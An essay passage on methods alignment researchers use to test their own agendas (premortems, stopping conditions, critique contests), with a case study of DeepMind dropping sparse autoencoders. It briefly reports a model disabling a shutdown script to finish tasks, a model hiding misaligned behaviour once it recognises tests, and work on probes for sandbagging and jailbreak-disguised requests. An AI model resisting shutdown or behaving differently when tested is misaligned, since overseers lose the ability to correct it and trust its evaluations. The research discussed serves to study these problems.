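Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, who described the bias blind spot in 2002, found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have produced such ratings, and still insisted that their own were accurate. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot, and that people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. A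 red-teaming exercise therefore has to make researchers produce specific objections they would not otherwise have looked for.

Suppose an interpretability team plans to spend two years on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes are meant to catch models that deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous capabilities. The team expects laboratories to run the probes before each release and hold back any model the probes flag.

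### Assume that the agenda has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the procedure that the psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader tells everyone to assume that it has failed spectacularly.
3. Each member privately writes down every possible reason, including those that politeness would normally rule out.
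4. The members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the leader, until the list is complete.
5. The leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The interpretability team might imagine that two years have passed and no laboratory uses its probes. One member writes that the probes worked only on models the team had trained to underperform. Another writes that each new model needed new probes, which were never ready before the model's release. A third writes that the probes flagged a model and the laboratory released it anyway, because nobody could show the managers anything the model had done wrong.

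The team could check the first reason within a month by borrowing models that another group trained differently. The third reason is more serious, because more accurate probes would not solve the problem. The team would have to find out how to turn a probe's warning into evidence that managers would act on, and might conclude that this work matters more than the probes.

The study most often cited for premortems is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The recovery might have been justified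 by a better plan, or the students might only have felt that they had dealt with the problem.

Collins also corrects Klein's popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The 1989 experiment Klein cited found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but it did not assess whether the reasons were good.

An experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers did assess quality. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run American nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems from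 real projects at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But the experiment's participants had no personal attachment to the torpedo plan, and finding more risks doesn't show that anyone would have cancelled a project.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) came closer to measuring what people do after a premortem. In its experiments, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined failing. Others imagined succeeding, imagined an unspecified outcome or weren't asked to imagine anything. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Participants could then act to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, but premortems didn't affect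 whether they did.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who imagined failing put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. An interpretability team could do the same by writing that its funding ran out or that powerful AI arrived too soon. Both are possible, but the team wouldn't learn from either whether probes were a good idea. The team could therefore require each member to give at least one reason why the agenda would have failed even with ample money and time.

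A researcher who works alone can also do a premortem. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found no significant difference in confidence between students who did one alone and those who did one in a group, but a study of only 43 students could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Imagine the opposite result

Another exercise, considering the opposite, takes only a few minutes and applies to one result at a time. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with firm views on capital punishment to judge studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find more fault with a study that contradicts them. The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the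 bias more. Considering the opposite also worked better in a parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

Suppose the team trains 50 models to underperform and the probes catch 45 of them. The team should then imagine that the same method had caught only five, and write down how it would have explained the failure. It would probably have said that a model trained to fake incompetence is a poor substitute for one that learns to do so by itself. If that objection would justify dismissing the bad result, it also justifies distrusting the actual one.

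The team should do the same with its rivals' work. If evaluations researchers catch 45 of the 50 with behavioural tests, the interpretability team will be tempted to call the models unrealistic. The team could ask whether it would have made that objection if the tests had caught five.

The 1984 experiments measured people's judgments soon after they received an instruction. They don't show whether anyone keeps up the habit without a reminder, or whether judging single studies more fairly leads researchers to choose a different agenda. The exercise also starts from a result the researcher already has, so it can't help with experiments she never thought of running.

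### Decide in advance when to stop

A stopping condition is a result that a team agrees in advance would end its agenda. To write one, the team identifies a claim that must be true for the agenda to work, then chooses a test, a pass mark and a deadline. It also writes down what it will do if the claim fails the test, and gives a copy to someone outside the team.

The interpretability team's agenda depends on probes catching what behavioural tests miss. Within a year, the team could ask another group for 20 models that hide a dangerous capability and have passed every behavioural test. It would set its probes to flag no more than 5% of honest models, so that they couldn't succeed by flagging everything. If the probes caught five or fewer of the 20, the team would stop pursuing the agenda.

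If the probes can really catch half of such models, the team has only about a 2% chance of stopping by mistake. If they can catch just 15%, it has about a 7% chance of continuing by mistake. But a disappointed team will want another attempt, and if it allows itself up to four, each with 20 new models, the chance that the weak probes pass at least once is:

1 − 0.933⁴ ≈ 24%

The condition should therefore also fix the number of attempts.

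Kahneman and Treisman could each explain away an unwelcome result within minutes, and a team that fails its own test will probably find an excuse as quickly. Writing down the stopping condition doesn't prevent this, but it lets colleagues and funders see that the team has changed its mind about the test. The team might also choose a pass mark that it is sure to reach, so the outside group should help set it. If failure means losing their jobs, the team members have a strong reason to keep going. A laboratory could reduce this pressure by promising to fund their next project. No known study has tested whether researchers who write stopping conditions follow them.

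### Why a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for a critic

Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate, a team member who argues against a plan regardless of their own view. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where from 1587 the devil's advocate looked for everything that counted against a candidate for sainthood. In a research team, the advocate would study the agenda, present the case against it and answer the team's replies before the leader decided what to do.

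Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments by the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues that cast doubt on this practice. In the first, people who all favoured a small sum discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The experimenters controlled the messages, and in some groups another member appeared to argue for a large sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

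Participants who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the case. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held, so the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's real opinion matters. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Some groups had a sincere dissenter. Others had a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned argument, was known to disbelieve it, or had not revealed an opinion. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any kind of devil's advocate.

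Surprisingly, the advocate who believed the argument also failed. She held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, and everyone knew she meant them. The only difference was that someone had asked her to play the part. Spirituality & Health suggests that people think differently when they know someone is acting, partly because nobody can persuade an actor to change position.

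Red-team exercises staged inside a team may backfire. If an interpretability researcher spends an afternoon pretending to think probes are useless, her colleagues may leave more confident in probes than before. It would be better to invite an evaluations researcher who really thinks they are useless. Even then, the team leader could weaken her effect by announcing that she will be playing the red team. She should be able to say what she thinks without that label whenever the team makes an important decision, not only at a special meeting.

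Premortems might suffer from the same problem, because people are again criticising a plan on request. However, each member can offer a reason she privately finds plausible, which is closer to sincere dissent. Nemeth and colleagues did not compare premortems with sincere dissent. They measured what people thought of after one discussion, and no participant had to give up a plan of their own. Someone who has spent ten years on probes might defend them as hard against a sincere critic as against an assigned one.

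### Paying outsiders to disagree

An organisation can look for sincere critics by offering prizes. It publishes its reasoning, explains what kind of criticism would matter, judges the entries and says what it will change. GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimating how much good they do per dollar, ran its Change Our Mind Contest in 2022. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran its AI Worldviews Contest the following year. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked entrants to address either how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Schukraft reported the outcome in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

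| | Change Our Mind Contest | AI Worldviews Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 49 | 135 |
| Prizes for entries | $99,500: two of $20,000, eight of $5,000 and 39 of $500 | $225,000: two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 |
| Award for a critique outside the contest | $20,000 to researchers at the Happier Lives Institute | $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute |

GiveWell extracted 100 suggestions from the entries and set up a system to track them. One of the two winning entries criticised GiveWell's analysis of a programme that disinfects drinking water, and GiveWell expected to change its estimate of that programme by roughly 5% to 10%. The Happier Lives Institute's critique, which had helped to inspire the contest, concerned deworming. GiveWell expected it to lower deworming's estimated cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and thought that this would have influenced $2 million to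 $8 million in funding. It did not expect the contest to change which charities it recommended.

The other winning entry, by Noah Haber, criticised GiveWell's method. It argued that a funder who picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance, and should therefore account for the uncertainty in each estimate. GiveWell said at the time that this might change its whole approach to uncertainty. Later, its researcher Salisbury replied that GiveWell already mostly dealt with the problem by adjusting the inputs to its estimates sceptically. In *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their...*, GiveWell agreed to publish a range for each estimate but still did not plan to follow Haber's recommendation to base its decisions on those ranges.

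GiveWell may be right about this, but it largely kept its way of making decisions after criticism of its method, while criticism of particular estimates led it to expect different numbers. Two entries are too few to establish a pattern, but alignment teams should watch for the same problem. An interpretability team could welcome many improvements to its probes without seriously considering whether it should be building them.

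The best evidence that self-criticism can change funding decisions comes from GiveWell, whose own staff red-teamed its four top charities in 2023 and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, gives a rough estimate that the exercise led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made in 2024, and prevented about $20 million that it would have made. The added grants were around 11% of the roughly $340 million that GiveWell granted that year.

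None of the laboratory experiments on premortems or dissent measured a change in allocation like this one. However, GiveWell calculated the effect itself and could only guess what it would have done otherwise. The biggest cause was a decision to combine several sources of disease data instead of relying on one. GiveWell could trace how such a correction affected a grant because it compares programmes by a common measure. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how much a probe or an evaluation reduces the risk from AI, so they would find it harder to tell which criticisms should change a budget.

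Open Philanthropy has reported much less about the effects of its contest. Several winning entries challenged beliefs used to justify particular kinds of alignment research. David Wheaton, for example, put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1%. If he were right, a team building probes to detect deceptive models would have less reason to do so. But Schukraft stressed that the judges did not endorse every conclusion, and warned researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to the best topics. The organisers later said the winning entries had not collectively changed even the judges' views very much. There is no known public account of which entry, if any, changed a judge's estimate or a grant.

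Schukraft called the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded that tournament, but by the time it made the award, it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. A funder can evidently pay for work that contradicts its views, although critics who hope for such grants may hesitate to criticize it too strongly.

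### Attacking the foundations of alignment agendas

People in alignment have proposed similar exercises for the field. In an ordinary science, a framework that makes bad predictions eventually loses support. One forum proposal argues that alignment researchers can't rely on this because they can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most. It recommends examining each framework's assumptions directly.

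A red team would take an agenda's theory of change and make the strongest case that it would fail. To save time, the agenda's leaders would join in only if the red team found a flaw that they thought worth discussing. This criticism can itself be technical research. For instance, Stuart Armstrong argued that almost any set of values is consistent with a person's behaviour, given suitable assumptions about how irrational that person is. His argument is a problem for ambitious value learning, an agenda for inferring what people value from what they do.

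Under the proposal, researchers need to agree only on whether an agenda would help to align a powerful system if it succeeded. That is an easier question than which agenda is best, and specialists can answer it without saying that anyone should switch agendas. Red-teaming is still hard in practice because few outsiders understand an agenda well enough to attack its foundations, and the people who do have often helped to build it.

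The 2026 forum post *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* puts the responsibility on individual researchers. Its author talked individually with about 75 fellows from five AI safety and governance fellowships and came to believe that many could not explain from first principles why AI is dangerous. The author argues that someone who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether a project matters, but was less sure that this applied to technical researchers, knowing fewer of them than governance fellows.

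According to the post, the fellowships encourage this. They last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors usually want help with their own agendas, and future employers can assess a finished paper more easily than a better understanding of the problem. Admitting confusion can also feel like admitting that one doesn't belong. Newcomers can therefore settle on a method before they have decided what the problem is.

The post recommends writing an argument for AI risk without consulting references, and noting each point where one gets stuck or relies on someone else's authority. Fellows could also study a senior researcher until they can predict that person's answers to new questions, or aim to explain one threat clearly to an intelligent outsider by the end of the fellowship.

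One objection is that researchers learn what makes a problem hard by working on it. The author partly agrees, and would rather have a fellowship that presses people for results than one that produces 30 confused people and no papers. An interpretability researcher may understand the limits of probes only after several have failed, but by then her reputation and skills depend on probes.

One researcher who replied to the post had told another group of fellows to keep checking how their work fits into a full solution, and to switch topics if part of the reasoning turns out to be wrong. He thought that alignment researchers could reach the frontier of a new subfield fairly easily. If so, switching is easier for them than for most scientists, and they have less excuse for carrying on after a red-team exercise has gone badly.

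No known study has followed alignment researchers who wrote out their own case for AI risk, held a premortem or invited critics to attack their agenda. Fellowships would be a convenient place to run the first one. They could ask fellows to name a preferred project when they arrive, have them write out their case for AI risk in the first week, and let them choose again before matching them with mentors. A fellow who changed her mind at that point would lose almost nothing by switching projects.

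## What has made alignment teams drop an agenda of their own?

An established team has more to lose by dropping a project than a fellow in her first week, because its papers, tools and reputation are at stake. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, nevertheless gave up much of its own programme and explained why in public. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts. In March 2025 the team published a test in which the technique did worse than a much simpler one, and said it would no longer prioritise this research. In December 2025 it gave up the larger goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

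### Two ways to read a model's activity

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called an activation. A linear probe checks whether activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and a standard algorithm chooses a weight for each number in the list. The probe scores a new activation by adding up the weighted numbers:

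score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A high score means the request is probably harmful. Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Many interpretability researchers suspect that a model gives each concept its own direction among the possible activations, and fits in more concepts than an activation has numbers by letting the directions overlap. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which approximates each activation x as a combination of learned directions d, or features:

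x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each z is the strength of one feature. Training adjusts the network to minimise:

squared error of the approximation + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features remain active for any one word. A person can look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name what they have in common. Early autoencoders found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, for example. The most ambitious hope was to list everything a model represents and search the list for signs of deception. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the autoencoder's, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately a few features could reconstruct an activation.

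### A test the favoured method should have passed

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders might have an edge. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. They expected a dense probe, which can use every number in the activation, to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A sparse probe, which can use only a few of the autoencoder's features, should pick up fewer of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar examples.

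They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test also disguised harmful requests with two jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. The harmless prompts that looked harmful differed too. Training might include a request to count the words in a dangerous prompt, while the test might include a request to repeat one in capitals.

The dense probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, meaning it scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A sparse probe with a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

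The DeepMind team's autoencoders might have done poorly because they were trained on ordinary text and missed features that matter in conversations. Smith and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning them on conversations and repeating the test, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These probes lost almost nothing on familiar examples but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding information about harmful intent.

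The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the two classes suspiciously well, and the team realised that only its harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them.

### The causes the team gives

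Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it was not enough by itself to make them change direction. They also cited poor results from other projects that used sparse autoencoders to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer their behaviour. Apollo Research had found that linear probes were better at detecting deception as well.

The closest parallel was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which tested probes under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a difference between the training and test examples. The researchers expected an autoencoder's readable features to help in all four. The autoencoders beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind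 test, so the confirmation was not entirely independent.

Nanda gave his own reasons in an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments on the DeepMind post. Several practical attempts had failed. Sparse autoencoders also missed some features and distorted others, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to finding things nobody had thought to look for. He said the harmful-intent test was only one factor, though a more emotionally salient one, and that his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. If researchers are affected more by their own failed experiments than by equally good ones from other people, a countermeasure that has them run an experiment may work better than one that has them read about it.

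Google DeepMind's December post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, adds that models had begun to show behaviour that researchers had only theorised about, such as evaluation awareness. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers took a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and measured the difference between the activations they produced. When the researchers subtracted this difference from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This simple method, called steering, did at least as well as anything based on sparse autoencoders.

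These explanations are plausible, but the team wrote them after making its decision, and nobody can tell from them which cause was necessary. The arrival of more interesting models can't alone explain why this team changed course, because every interpretability team could use such models or read about them. The failed predictions explain the timing better. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda thought he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve its reconstruction scores, and much more once it began asking what the technique could do.

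### Critics who had said so years earlier

Outsiders had been asking that question for some time. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that interpretability was probably the wrong tool for almost any practical purpose. He wrote that if DeepMind discovered that a model was deceptive, ordinary prompting would be far more likely to have revealed it than interpretability. He also doubted that anyone could make a model safe by listing its features, since a feature that recognises guns doesn't make a model dangerous. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed with this way of judging new science, arguing that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. A month later, an interpretability researcher from Apollo Research argued the opposing case with Charbel-Raphaël in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius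 Discuss Interpretability*.

In *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper (2024) made the narrower complaint that Anthropic kept publishing attractive examples from sparse autoencoders instead of comparing the technique with other methods on practical tasks. He still thought the technique might be useful. He had registered ten predictions about the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders. All the outcomes he had considered more likely than not occurred, and none of the others did. In particular, the paper did not show that sparse autoencoders were competitive at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

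| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 onwards | Researchers argue repeatedly that interpretability must prove useful in practice |
| August 2023 | Charbel-Raphaël publishes his critique |
| October 2023 | Anthropic promotes sparse autoencoder results from a very small model |
| May 2024 | Anthropic extends the method to a large model, and Casper asks for comparisons with simpler methods |
| March 2025 | The DeepMind team publishes its test and lowers the priority of sparse autoencoders |
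| December 2025 | The team announces its wider change of strategy |

The team made its first change about 19 months after Charbel-Raphaël's critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Charbel-Raphaël thanks Nanda in it for his feedback, so Nanda knew the objection before his team spent much of a year on sparse autoencoders. Ignorance of the argument therefore doesn't explain the delay. Similarly, the cancer specialists mostly kept their own opinions after learning what their colleagues thought.

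The critics probably did contribute, however. Google DeepMind thanks Casper and several others for making the same points earlier, and the test the team later ran closely matches Casper's demand that a technique beat simpler methods at a useful task. The critics may therefore have supplied the standard, while the team concluded from its own experiments that sparse autoencoders did not meet it. There is no way to know whether the team would have adopted that standard without the critics.

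Google DeepMind particularly credits Rohin Shah, who had often discussed these questions with the team and reached many of the same conclusions long before it did. Shah works at DeepMind and co-wrote the report on the harmful-intent test. He seems to have been the kind of sincere dissenter who helped participants in Nemeth's experiments, and unlike an outside critic, he could keep arguing with the team for years.

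### Proxy tasks and baselines as a countermeasure

The team has since turned its experience into a procedure. Researchers first choose what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help make advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently under test. Because they can't study future models, they then choose a proxy task that they can score objectively today, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model. They should ask whether success at the task would make them think they were closer to the goal, and choose another task if it would not.

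The researchers then try the simplest methods as baselines, such as rewriting a prompt or reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They develop something more complicated only if the baselines fail. When curiosity leads them to explore without a proxy task, they set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

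Baselines address the law of the hammer more directly than proxy tasks do. A researcher who only has to show that her method works can keep succeeding for years, like the chess players whose familiar mate did win the game. If she also has to show that it works better than a simple alternative, she must give serious attention to another method, possibly one she would never have chosen.

A researcher can still defeat the purpose of a baseline comparison by choosing a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to being misled by one. When they compared probes that read only the last word of each text, the sparse autoencoder won on 2.2% of the datasets. It won on 19.6% when they let it combine information from the whole text but still limited the ordinary probes to the last word. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the autoencoder's share of wins fell to 8.7%. A team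 that had stopped at the second comparison would have published a misleadingly good result for its favourite method. Someone who expects the baseline to win should therefore design it, and researchers from rival subfields could usefully do this.

A proxy task can also mislead researchers who succeed at it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. Such a detector could score very well and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, even if it produces no understanding. This is a serious problem if understanding becomes valuable only after many years. But proxy tasks can still test for understanding. The Google DeepMind team would accept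 a correct prediction about how a model will respond to a particular change, and Anthropic's auditing game tests understanding almost directly.

### Was harmful intent a fair test?

Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's auditing game, thought the DeepMind team had chosen a poor test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder broke every activation into readable features and missed nothing, a probe using a few of those features might not handle unfamiliar examples any better than a dense probe. In his view, the team had really tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would.

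Smith and colleagues partly agree. They wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should win. Their experiment could not distinguish between two possible explanations for the result. Harmful intent may be a vague idea that depends on who labels the examples. No handful of features would then capture it, which would suggest a basic limit on the method. Their autoencoders may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, in which case better training might help.

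The 2026 checks by Korznikov and colleagues also count against sparse autoencoders, but they make the result harder to interpret. The researchers trained some autoencoders normally and handicapped others by fixing important parts at or near random values. If the usual measures detect meaningful features, the normal autoencoders should have scored much higher. They scored 0.90 for interpretability, against 0.87 for the handicapped ones. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 for making precise edits to what a model knows.

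An autoencoder with largely random features was therefore almost as good at sparse probing as a real one. This supports Marks, because a probing score is apparently weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's true concepts. But the DeepMind team was also asking whether the technique was useful, and doing worse than a method that needs fewer resources counts against its usefulness, whatever the explanation.

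In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them, including a type that the DeepMind team had developed, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This strongly supports the team's regret about measuring its progress by reconstruction in 2024.

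The fourth type, called TopK, allows a fixed number of features to be active at once. It recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% in an easier version where all were equally common. The large difference between designs gives some support to the view that the method may still mature. Smith and colleagues also mention a newer design that reduces some of the known distortions, and *Methodological disaster zone* cites a later paper that replies to one of the negative results that had influenced the team and claims that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering. Neither development shows that the team was wrong to change its priorities in 2025. The team had said that it might return to the technique if somebody solved the main problems.

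Marks also concluded that when ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders, researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. He doesn't count a probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify requests and learn nothing from its weights. The DeepMind team had mostly concluded, more narrowly, that one technique was overrated. Interpretability specialists might well prefer that conclusion, since it lets them drop one technique and keep the others.

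Marks's own preferred use for interpretability had run into similar trouble. He wanted to use it to remove a bias from a classifier when no available data could separate the bias from the skill the classifier was meant to learn. He and his colleagues had shown how to do this with gender bias in a classifier that read people's biographies. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. This made Marks less confident the method would succeed on harder cases, but he still thought the argument for it was sound.

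### How far did the team put the hammer down?

Smith and colleagues used the image themselves in their first post, writing that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail." By December, the Google DeepMind team said its new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability. The team had previously used models' internals only to understand the models. It now accepted any work that involved either a model's internals or an attempt to understand its behaviour.

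One investigation suggests that the change was real. Researchers had seen Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. DeepMind's interpretability team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down mattered more. The team added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. It stopped the investigation there, without using any of its specialist tools to look inside the model for an instinct for self-preservation.

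Their choice of problems has changed less. The team deliberately looks for problems that suit its existing skills, such as manipulating activations and investigating strange behaviour in depth. This could be a sophisticated version of the habit that Kaplan described. But in his talk, Nanda described starting with everything that might help advanced AI go well, keeping what seems essential, and only then asking which of those problems interpretability researchers are best placed to solve. That order makes this a reasonable use of comparative advantage, like Ann's decision to stay in interpretability. Interpretability researchers also decide what seems essential, though, so their skills could still bias the choice.

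The first post said the team would turn to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. The team has not published how much time or computing power it moved, so outsiders know more about its stated priorities than about how it allocates its resources. Three weeks after the December post, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection of sparse autoencoders used in the harmful-intent test. The release is consistent with the team's stated plan, which made the technique a lower priority but kept it as one of the team's tools. Much of the work may also have been finished before the change.

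There is a little evidence about individuals. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead. In the exchange that Marks copied, Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the harmful-intent report, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He also said that since the early experiments he had done little mechanistic interpretability and had worked on evaluations and other uses of models' internals. He is the clearest example in this case of someone whose belief and work both changed, although the evidence is his own account.

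The team now urges other interpretability researchers to follow its example, and argues that the next person to join the field would usually do more good with its new approach than with the old one. This may be correct, but a team subject to the law of the hammer would say the same about whatever it was working on, so the new approach also needs testing against alternatives.

### MIRI changed for another reason, and Anthropic continued

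MIRI changed its strategy after slow progress in its own research, not after a contest between methods. In late 2020 the institute said that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had progressed too slowly and that its leaders no longer had much hope for it. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI had concluded that technical alignment work was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of systems more capable than people.

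Contrary to what one would expect from the law of the hammer, MIRI, an institute known for mathematical theory, decided that persuading governments was more urgent. It didn't have to change its view of the problem to do so. It had long held that alignment was extremely difficult, and that belief, combined with rapid progress in AI, led it to the new strategy. The DeepMind team did almost the reverse, keeping many of its skills but changing its view of what it needed to understand. MIRI's agent foundations researchers left during 2024, and some continued similar work elsewhere. The institute's allocation therefore changed partly because people left, and their own priorities may have changed very little.

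Anthropic's interpretability team faced much the same criticism as DeepMind's but kept its agenda. Casper wrote that the team's members knew about his objections. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) opened with an essay by Chris Olah, a founder of the field, on the next five hurdles for mechanistic interpretability. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that working out what models are thinking is of overriding importance. A team with that much support from its chief executive has less reason to reconsider its agenda, but it can also keep working on a correct idea that takes a long time to produce results.

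Anthropic continued its agenda but also used practical tests. It ran the auditing game, and its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the main example Google DeepMind uses to argue for a pragmatic approach. Google DeepMind describes the Anthropic researchers behind that work as following their curiosity until they understand what is happening, and using an objective task mainly as a check at the end, which is a looser version of what DeepMind recommends. The comparison gives no reason to call one team open-minded and the other stubborn, and it is still unclear which team made the better choice.

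### What cases chosen for having changed can prove

This section includes the DeepMind team because it changed its mind and wrote about it in detail. This one case is enough to refute the claim that specialists never abandon a favourite method while they still have the money and staff to continue with it. The dates also show that hearing a good objection was not enough to make this team change quickly.

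Such cases can't show how often a failed test leads to a change, because they leave out the teams that didn't change. Suppose that 40 of 50 alignment teams compared their method with a strong baseline, and that four of those 40 then dropped their agenda, as did one of the other ten. The rate is 10% in both groups. In this invented example the comparisons made no difference, but studying only the five teams that changed would suggest that they did, since four of the five had made one.

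Teams that ran a disappointing test and carried on are hard to find, because they may never have published the test. Teams that changed direction quietly are also hard to find, and outsiders can only guess at their reasons. For example, Charbel-Raphaël suspected that Redwood Research had stopped doing interpretability because other methods worked better.

To estimate how baselines affect whether teams drop an agenda, someone would have to list the teams and their agendas at a fixed date, before knowing which would change, and then follow all of them. They would also need to record how good each test was, its result, and what the team decided afterward, because a team is right to keep a method that does well in a fair test.

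## Do rotations between subfields change what researchers choose to work on?

The DeepMind team discovered the limits of sparse autoencoders after spending much of a year on them. A rotation would let a researcher try several methods before she has spent that long on one. Bioscience doctoral programs have long used rotations, and alignment fellowships have the mentors and the time to do the same.

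### How laboratory rotations work

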